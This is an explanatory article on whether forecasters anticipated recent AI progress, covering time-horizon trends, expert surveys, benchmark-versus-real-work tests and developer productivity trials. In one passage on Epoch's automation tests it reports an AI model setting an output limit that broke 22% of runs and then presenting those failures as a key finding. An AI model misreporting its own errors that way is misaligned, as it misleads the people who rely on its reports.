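Ge and colleagues also propose a reason for a slowdown. They divide capability into the strength of the basic model and the boost from *reasoning*, the practice of training a model to work through intermediate steps before it answers, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024. In their model the two multiply:

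capability = base × (1 + reasoning boost)

Each technology follows its own S-curve. The researchers prove that when several technologies arrive one after another and their effects multiply, total capability can keep growing roughly exponentially as each new technology takes over from the previous one. Once the final one levels off, so does the total. On this view, continued exponential growth requires continued breakthroughs. The researchers estimate the midpoint of the S-curve for basic models at November 2024 and for reasoning at June 2026.

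Ge and colleagues' single S-curve fits past data much better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 against 340. But they caution that the comparison is unfair, because they chose their curve to minimise errors in the time horizon itself, whereas METR minimised errors in its logarithm. Squared errors in the horizon depend mostly on the few newest models, whose horizons are by far the longest, so METR's curve was at a disadvantage. The S-curve also has an extra adjustable parameter, and nobody had tested either curve on models released later. Ge and colleagues consider continued exponential growth plausible and present their account as an alternative to it.

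The two forecasts are similar until about July 2026. After that, METR's forecast keeps accelerating while the two-part model's levels off. Scores from autumn 2026 on Tier 4, ARC and the Remote Labor Index are hard to reconcile with an early plateau. But these scores are percentages on fixed tests, so they can't show whether time horizons are still doubling every seven months.

Longer time horizons might not settle the argument, because supporters of the two-part model can attribute continued growth to another breakthrough, which the model allows. To make the model testable, they would have to specify in advance what would count as a breakthrough as large as reasoning, and how long growth could continue without one before they abandoned the model.

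## Did forecasters see recent AI progress coming?

Researchers and professional forecasters have put dates and numbers on what they expect from AI, and enough of those dates have passed to check some of the predictions. Some predicted when a machine would be able to do a particular task, some predicted a benchmark score a year ahead, and others predicted AI companies' revenue or AI's effect on society. A forecaster can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another.

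### Researchers' dates

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its best-known question concerns *high-level machine intelligence*, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents judge whether this is feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. Each gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fit a curve to each person's answers, then average the curves.

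In the 2016 survey, the average curve reached 50% in 2061, and in the 2022 survey it reached 50% in 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that by autumn 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date had moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

Researchers changed their minds much less about specific tasks. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, though it moved later for 11 of them. Most of the tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move earlier.

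The wording of a question can change forecasts more than a year of AI news does. In 2023, half the respondents named the years by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and their 50% date was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and their 50% date was 34 years away. Another group answered a similar question about when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Their 50% date was 2116, about 70 years later than the date for every task. Grace and colleagues do not know why, though these respondents had first considered particular jobs such as surgeon and truck driver.

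Wording probably does not explain the 13-year jump, because both surveys used the same mixture of wordings. But because wording affects the answers, no single date from these surveys deserves much trust. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that surveys like these may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. The journal version of the 2023 survey, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which somewhat reduces this concern.

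The researchers' forecasts about mathematics turned out to be far too cautious. In 2023 they expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median date for solving such a problem was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Also in September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids.

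A median of 2054 leaves some chance of an early solution, so one early success does not by itself refute the forecast. It is striking, though, that the milestone seemed no closer at the end of 2024 than it had a year earlier. (The two figures may come from different ways of combining answers, so the small difference between them means little.)

The researchers' earlier forecasts were more accurate. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 2016 survey's forecasts for 32 milestones with what had happened about six years later, and judged them "just right" overall. The worst misses came afterwards, which is a reason to doubt that AI researchers always underestimate their field.

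### A tournament across several fields

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or disease, and others were *superforecasters*, people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by 2025.

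Four of the questions were about AI, and on all four, progress was faster than most participants expected. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome.

| What happened | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
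| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Events with a 10% probability should happen one time in ten, so a single surprise is weak evidence of poor forecasting. Four surprises are stronger evidence, even though the same advances in language models probably led to all of them. The four events together can't be more likely than the least likely one, so the superforecasters' estimates implied at most a 2.3% chance that all four would happen, however closely they were linked.

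The participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. A general tendency to underestimate change would have produced errors in the same direction in both fields.

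Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The institute explains that these rules did well because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no sign that it beat the trend rule.

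*The AI Risk Spectrum* describes earlier contests organised by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt.

Forecasters underestimated benchmark progress in a contest that began in 2021, and again in the follow-up for 2023. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that AI experts underestimated it even more. In the 2022 tournament, however, AI specialists came closer than superforecasters, so neither AI expertise nor forecasting skill has been reliably better.

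### One year ahead

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict where several measures of AI would stand at the end of that year. It recruited the 421 participants mostly through social media and its newsletter. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Measure | Level at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
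| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
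| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exactly right, and the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. The largest benchmark error was on Cybench. On the ability scale that corrects for the S-curve, forecasters expected only about half of the actual gain. Some who explained their answers had not extended the existing trend. Others misjudged companies rather than AI, because they thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking.

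Forecasters underestimated AI revenue by nearly a factor of two, though revenue measures adoption more than capability. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic together were already earning about $6.4 billion a year. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow about 3.4-fold. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, closer to the outcome but still well below it.

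These forecasters were unusual in that half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Those who expected it after 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it sooner, which suggests that the group did not do well on benchmarks only because its members always expect rapid progress. The group overestimated how worried the public would become, perhaps because its members were so worried themselves.

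### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which began in June 2025. In its first months the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 people who work on AI policy, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Because many of them answer repeatedly, the institute can see whether they revise their views.

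Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panelists predicted METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, a stricter standard than the usual 50%. The best published figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This was already above the public's year-end forecast and close to the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

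The experts' median is almost exactly what the older trend would give, with no allowance for faster growth. From 1.5 hours in late April, doubling every seven months gives about 3.4 hours at the end of December, while doubling every four months gives about 6.4. The panelists may not have extrapolated like this. As in the AI Digest survey, their starting figure was out of date, because METR had not yet published its result for Mythos.

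The experts also expected growth to slow sharply after 2026. Their median date for a horizon of eight hours was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes about one and a quarter doublings, so their two forecasts imply that each doubling would take more than two years. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, and the public by 2037.

In the same survey, panelists reconsidered how much AI will matter by 2040, on a scale where level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, and 11% lowered their answer by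 more than one level.

Forecasters could have followed AI progress closely and still made such small revisions. Someone who had already expected nine months of rapid progress would have had no reason to revise their forecast, and AI's importance in 2040 will depend on much besides the latest models. The time-horizon forecasts are better evidence of underestimation because they can be checked against METR's measurements.

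Another LEAP question led to a dispute about what panelists had predicted. They read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. Critics objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious, since it included household robots that make coffee and AI that could handle about half of eight-hour freelance software jobs. No option described less progress. The researchers replied that panelists had to choose only the *best match*, so someone who expected almost no progress could still choose "slow".

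The other objection, which was harder to answer, was that the institute had reported the answers as probabilities when the question asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030. Someone who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" and someone who thinks this is only slightly more likely than not should both answer 30%, so the answer does not reveal how likely either of them thinks rapid progress is. The institute accepted the criticism and corrected both its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. It replaced the original claim of a 23% chance of rapid progress with the statement that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the rapid scenario fits best.

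### Halfway between two trends

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts were also too cautious, but less so, and that leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments those leaders expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, so his ranking is less reliable than one from a forecasting tournament, but he included his own mistakes.

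In August 2025, as a member of the LEAP panel, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most panelists', but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but the best score had reached 53% by the end of 2025. About eight months before Todd made his forecasts, the AI Digest group had predicted 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, so having more recent information did not guarantee a better forecast.

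Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also had not fully appreciated that, at low scores, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

To see how much the first mistake can distort a forecast, suppose a quantity has been doubling every seven months and now seems to double every four. Over the next 21 months, the old trend would multiply it by 8 and the new one by about 38. A forecaster who assumes a number of doublings halfway between the two would expect it to grow about 17-fold. If the faster trend continues, that forecast will be less than half the actual value.

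In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Cade Massey and George Wu (2005) studied how people react when a trend may have changed. Participants saw a series of red and blue balls, drawn at first from a mostly red source. Before each draw, there was a fixed chance of a permanent switch to a mostly blue one. Participants knew this chance and the mix of colours in each source. After each draw, they estimated the probability that the switch had already happened.

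The correct answer follows from two steps. If p is the probability that the switch has already happened and q is the chance of a switch before the next draw, then just before that draw the probability is:

p′ = p + q(1 − p)

Drawing a blue ball multiplies the odds p′/(1 − p′) by the chance of drawing blue from the mostly blue source divided by the chance of drawing blue from the mostly red one. The table shows this for two illustrative cases in which the first two balls are blue.

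| | After one blue ball | After two blue balls |
|---|---|---|
| Switches are rare (2%) and each source is 60% one colour | 3% | 7% |
| Switches are common (20%) and each source is 90% one colour | 69% | 96% |

The same two balls are weak evidence in the first case and nearly conclusive evidence in the second. Massey and Wu found that people focused mainly on the balls and too little on the process that produced them, a mistake they call *system neglect*. People therefore over-reacted when switches were rare and the evidence was noisy, and under-reacted when switches were common and the evidence was clear.

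AI in early 2025 arguably resembled the second case. Companies had recently introduced reasoning models, and the reported FrontierMath record had risen from 2% to 24%. If new methods often change the pace of progress and benchmark results are a clear sign of such a change, the experiments suggest that people will adjust their forecasts too little towards the new trend. Todd's halfway forecasts are consistent with this.

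The forecasts could also reflect sensible caution. Massey and Wu's participants knew how often switches happened, whereas nobody knew how often AI progress changes speed. A forecaster who thought the two trends equally likely could reasonably choose a number between them, even though it would be wrong if either trend continued. One change of trend can't show whether people under-react in general. Researchers would need many such episodes, including apparent accelerations that faded.

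Some forecasters have updated quickly. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace all of a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. They now expect AI that outperforms the best human researchers at AI research to arrive in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this only an even chance before 2029. The November revision could be a prompt response to strong evidence or an over-reaction to a single estimate, and it should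 be clear which by the end of 2027.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

People have also expected far too much from AI. In 2016, Ford announced that it would put cars without steering wheels or pedals into a commercial ride service by 2021. In 2019, Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road within about a year. Yet at the end of 2024, driverless cars provided only 0.27% of ride-hailing trips in the United States.

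Also in 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. Hospitals still employ and train them. A radiologist also talks to other doctors, carries out procedures and takes responsibility for a diagnosis, so even a program that read every scan perfectly would not do the whole job.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four predictions as misses: Hinton's, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code in 2025, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The only other prediction it had settled by September 2026, a gold-medal performance at the mathematical Olympiad, came true. But the site collects the loudest predictions, which are likely to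 be bolder than most, and five cases are too few for a meaningful success rate. Some are also hard to grade, since people can disagree about what it means for an AI agent to join the workforce.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, is an optimistic forecast that has been tested more carefully. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the speed they had described. They later raised this to about 75%. They had therefore overestimated the pace, though by much less than the superforecasters had underestimated progress in mathematics. The scenario also underestimated revenue. It gave the largest AI company annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when, according to Todd, Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

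Many of the failed predictions concerned physical machines, whole jobs or widespread use, while many of the worst underestimates concerned tests that software can take alone. A robotaxi company needs very high reliability, permission to operate and a fleet of cars, whereas solving a mathematical problem takes only one correct proof. Revenue is an exception because most forecasters underestimated it even though it depends on widespread use. Todd overestimated it, with a median forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies by the end of 2026, though he thought a much lower figure possible.

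### Why knowing the numbers was not enough

Most of these forecasters realised how much AI had changed, so they did not make the mistake that change blindness and shifting baselines explain. In the 2016 survey, 65% of the researchers said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first, and only 11% said the opposite, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Most respondents in 2023 also said progress in their area had sped up. The AI Digest survey gave people the current scores, so they did not have to remember them.

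The forecasters had less excuse than the translator who kept no record of her corrections, and their errors have several other plausible causes. Some forecasters started from figures that were months old. Some assumed that an old trend would return, or that a test would stay hard because it looked hard. Exponential growth bias may also have contributed, but we can't distinguish it from a considered belief that growth would slow by looking at the forecasts alone.

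Change blindness could have affected the public's forecasts more, because many people do not follow benchmarks and may not have known how far AI had come. Specialists often had trouble judging what the latest results implied. Todd had followed FrontierMath closely, yet he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027. He thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas, and he could not have learned the size of that gap by comparing old and new models side by side.

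## Do people overlook real progress, or do benchmarks overstate it?

Many of the forecasts that proved too low were about benchmark scores. If those scores overstate how much better AI has become at things people need, then someone who saw little progress may have been right. There are four main explanations for a gap between measured progress and public impressions. AI may be improving at tasks that most people never try. Benchmarks may measure abilities that matter less in real work. People may misjudge their own experience with AI. They may also believe what suits their interests and earlier opinions. More than one of these can be true, and some would make people overestimate AI.

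### Progress on tasks most people never try

In late 2024, a wave of articles declared that AI progress had hit a wall. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) replied in a TIME essay, *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, that progress had continued where few people could see it. In June 2023, the best model barely beat chance on the hardest questions in a test of PhD-level science. By September 2024, OpenAI's o1 had outscored human specialists. The top score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software problems, rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. Most people do neither graduate-level science nor software maintenance, so they had no reason to notice these gains, though they did notice that chatbots still miscounted the letters in "strawberry".

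Lovely had recently believed the opposite. In a companion post, *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* (2025), he quotes his own June 2024 remark that he had seen only marginal improvements since GPT-4.

The essay is better evidence that scores rose than that users missed something useful. Lovely judged public opinion from press coverage and did not survey anyone. His companion post cited a paper reporting that materials scientists who used AI discovered 44% more materials. MIT later reviewed that paper and concluded it should be withdrawn from public discourse, and TIME removed its reference to it.

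Some usage figures support him. The science scores came from reasoning models, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in August 2025 that the share of free ChatGPT users who used such models each day had risen from under 1% to 7%. Among Plus subscribers, the share had risen from 7% to 24%. These figures are more than a year old and count reasoning models of any strength, so they do not show how many people use the strongest models now.

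Access to a better model may not be enough for people to notice the improvement. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) told readers that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 would not be noticeably better than its Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and that the difference would appear on difficult, complex or long tasks. This is one experienced user's opinion, but it fits the earlier example of someone who uses a chatbot only to tidy up emails.

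The remaining faults may also be getting harder to see. Mollick (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that AI still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, but no longer mainly through simple errors. A casual user who saw a model miscount letters could underrate it even if it was good at physics, but could start to overrate it as such errors disappear.

### What happens when workers misjudge the tool

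Someone who underestimates an AI system may also get less out of it. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, built a mathematical model of a worker who sets up each project, lets an AI system attempt it, and then checks and corrects the result. More checking makes each project likelier to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects:

chance of success = 1 − e^(−a − t)

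successful projects = chance of success × total hours/(setup time + t)

Here a is the AI's strength at the task and t is the time the worker spends checking each project. The worker chooses t to maximise the number of successful projects, but has to rely on their own estimate of a. The table applies the model to an invented case with 100 working hours and one hour of setup per project.

| How often the AI succeeds alone | Worker's estimate | Checking time per project | Successful projects |
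|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 1.15 hours | 32 |
| 18% | 18% | 0.85 hours | 35 |
| 45% | 45% | 0.18 hours | 46 |
| 45% | 18% | 0.85 hours | 41 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.61 hours | 38 |
| 30% | 50% | None | 30 |

When the AI's success rate rises from 18% to 45%, a worker who realises this completes about 11 more projects. A worker who keeps checking as carefully as before completes only about six more, so the improvement seems smaller than it is. Overestimating the AI can be worse, because a worker who mistakes a 30% success rate for 50% stops checking and completes fewer projects than with no AI. Qi and Wang show that when workers overestimate AI, a more capable system can reduce their total output over some range.

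Qi and Wang's model fixes the worker's error in advance and does not include learning. They argue that the error could persist because performance varies between tasks, new models arrive every few months, and workers rarely find out whether advice they ignored was correct. They also cite a 2026 report in which 54% of workers had bypassed AI tools in the past month and done tasks by hand, while another 33% had not used AI at all. In another survey, 62% of employees called AI significantly overhyped, while 86% said they were not using their AI tools fully. WalkMe and GoTo, which published these figures, sell workplace software. Some workers who bypass a tool may also have learned, correctly, that it does the job badly.

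### High scores and unfinished work

Epoch AI has tested whether high-scoring models can do its own staff's work. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, the Epoch researcher Anson Ho described giving AI agents three tasks that people there had done. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each task trying to get the agents to succeed, but they failed all three.

In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported on a larger set of regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. The test covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Hong and colleagues still count that as failure, because a manager would have rejected or returned every piece of that work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set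 an output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six newer models, none of which met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of Epoch's capability index, but Fable met 82% of the requirements on average and Astra 65%. Two models that look equal on a combination of benchmarks can therefore differ a lot at real work. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and have trouble picking out the most important findings. They did better at analysing a data centre, where two Claude models matched a contractor, though not an employee.

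A result of "none on any task" can make AI look more static than it is. Before the October results, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI can do, the number of passes could stay at zero while AI takes over more of the work.

Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmarks can overstate how useful models are. Designers often set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones, not to match what a job requires. They also prefer tasks that are easy to grade. And companies sometimes train models specifically to score well on the benchmark.

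Longer and messier tests reduce some of these problems. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built AA-Briefcase from four simulated projects, each lasting several weeks, with thousands of files and 91 tasks in total. Claude Fable 5, since replaced by newer versions, met more of the requirements than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. That figure is low partly because the scoring is all-or-nothing, so a model gets no credit for a task it gets mostly right.

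Scores have also risen steeply on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects rather than exam questions. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expected gains on that index and two similar tests to come with real usefulness. But they noted that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not show that AI could do a whole job.

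### Why useful technology can spread slowly

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that even an AI system that does useful work may change little at first. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. Each takes its own time, and people and institutions need time to adapt. They also class electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean trivial. In a restatement later that year, they emphasised that benefits and harms arise when people put AI to use, so there is a long chain of causes between a more capable model and any effect on society.

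The newsletter Understanding AI made a similar argument in October 2025, using the example of electric motors. Manufacturers could buy them in the 1880s, but factories did not use them widely until the 1920s. A steam-powered factory drove all its machines from one large shaft, and owners gained most from electricity once they redesigned the building around a motor at each workstation.

Understanding AI also examined a widely quoted MIT finding that 95% of companies' AI pilot projects brought little or no return. That figure applied to custom-built tools, while 40% of pilots based on general models such as ChatGPT led to successful use.

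If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, someone whose office has not changed would be wrong to conclude that AI has not improved. Their account also allows for fast growth in particular markets, though AI companies' revenue has exceeded most forecasts, which counts against the idea that adoption is slow everywhere.

### Developers who felt faster

People who use AI every day can still be wrong about what it does for them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 programmers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, lasting about two hours on average, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When AI was allowed,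 the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| Who estimated the effect | Change in time when programmers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Economists, beforehand | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts, beforehand | −38% |
| The programmers, beforehand | −24% |
| The programmers, afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

On a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the programmers believed they had taken about 80 minutes with AI, but they had taken about 119. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving they perceived.

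The programmers' forecasts correlated fairly well with how long tasks took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they were not bad at judging time in general. But nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so to judge the effect of AI they had to estimate how long the task would have taken the other way. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less time writing code and more time writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the results. Some said that AI made the work less effortful, and they may have mistaken less effort for less time. Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that the lower effort caused the slowdown.

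The result covers developers who used early-2025 tools on large, demanding projects they knew very well. Becker and colleagues warned against applying it to unfamiliar or newer projects, where AI might well help. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, found it believable that AI had slowed the work at the time, but much harder to believe that later models would. The participant had also kept some important or daunting tasks out of the trial to avoid having to do them without AI.

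That problem grew in the follow-up, which began in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In its February report, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for ten programmers from the first trial (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for 47 new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both results are consistent with no effect. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had withheld tasks that they did not want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse. METR thinks the speedup was probably larger than measured but calls its data very weak evidence of its size. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a speedup of about 20%, using assumptions that deliberately lean towards a large effect.

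A person can overestimate how much AI helps and still underestimate how much it has improved. Suppose a programmer always believes that AI saves 20% of her time. If AI at first made her 19% slower and later made her 18% faster, her belief would go from badly wrong to nearly right, but she would notice no improvement. These figures are METR's central estimates, and the second is too uncertain to show that any real programmer's results changed this much. The 2025 trial measured people's beliefs about AI's effect at only one time, so it isn't evidence that they exaggerate AI progress.

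METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in spring 2026. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast, but the medians on three questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ because AI can speed up tasks that were hardly worth doing. On one of the value questions, respondents estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027, a smaller gain than in the previous year. Only about 2% of the people whom METR emailed took part, and the survey did not measure their work. METR looked closely at seven people who gave at least two answers of 10 or more. It could see public results of the AI-assisted work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

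Users may also miss problems that fall on their colleagues, as when a programmer finishes early and doesn't see the hours that someone else spends checking the code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that measures software teams' work. Individual output had risen, but review times, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had risen several times faster.

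### Interests and earlier opinions

There is little evidence that people see what they want to see in AI. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, believes that the need to raise money has pushed AI leaders into unrealistic promises, according to Understanding AI. Critics who have built an audience by predicting failure also have a motive to exaggerate. But a motive does not show that someone exaggerated, and someone who did may still privately judge AI accurately.

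The most relevant data come from METR's survey, in which its own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR suspects that they knew about the 2025 trial and corrected their estimates towards the truth, but says they may also have corrected too far, or their work may offer fewer opportunities for AI to help. An earlier belief may therefore have made them more or less accurate, and the survey cannot show which. Lovely gave up a public position when the results changed, although a single case shows little about how common that is.

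A direct test would be to show the same AI outputs to people with different interests at stake and pay a random subset for accurate judgments. If payment brought their answers closer together, those interests were probably affecting what they reported. If it made no difference, they may sincerely have seen the outputs differently, or the payment may have been too small.

### A study that could separate the explanations

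A panel could include this test and follow perhaps 2,000 people in different occupations for two years. Researchers would give a random half of them the strongest model available and leave the others with whatever they normally use. Random assignment matters because people who seek out the best models probably differ from other users in many ways.

Every three months, participants would rate the same saved AI answers without seeing their dates or sources. They would also choose between older and newer models' answers to everyday requests and to difficult problems in their own field. Some pairs would come from the same model, to catch false alarms. Participants would report which AI systems they had used and for what, and researchers would check those reports against the usage records of people who agreed to share them. Participants would then estimate how much AI had changed over the past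 year. Finally, they would do several short tasks, with and without AI in random order, and other people would grade the results without knowing which were done with AI.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Progress is out of sight | People see little difference on everyday requests but prefer newer answers to hard problems in their field, and those given the strongest model report more change |
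| Scores run ahead of usefulness | Benchmark scores rise, but even people with the strongest model do the set tasks little better than a year before |
| People misread their experience | Estimates of time saved differ from measured times, even among heavy users |
| Interests shape reports | People with similar access and results give different estimates according to their stakes, and payment for accuracy narrows the difference |

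If users' standards were rising as well, ratings of the saved answers would fall while people continued to prefer newer answers to older ones.

The set tasks would have to be short and the same for everyone, or people would avoid tasks they didn't want to do without AI, as METR's programmers did. METR has suggested returning to fixed tasks, though these are less like the work people choose for themselves. METR also wants to survey the same workers again, which would show whether the gains they predicted match those they later report. But without timed or graded work, someone could overestimate AI's help by the same amount in both surveys and appear to have forecast it perfectly.

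## How do organisations come to treat warning signs as normal?

Companies that develop AI test each model, keep the results, and have written down which results would oblige them to act. They should therefore be less likely than their users to miss gradual change, because nobody has to remember what last year's model could do. But people in an organisation can keep every record and still change their minds about what a warning means.

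In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how the American space agency NASA twice came to treat warning signs as normal. She calls this process the *normalization of deviance*, in which an organisation comes to accept departures from its own safety standards because no disaster has followed. Her best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

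### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

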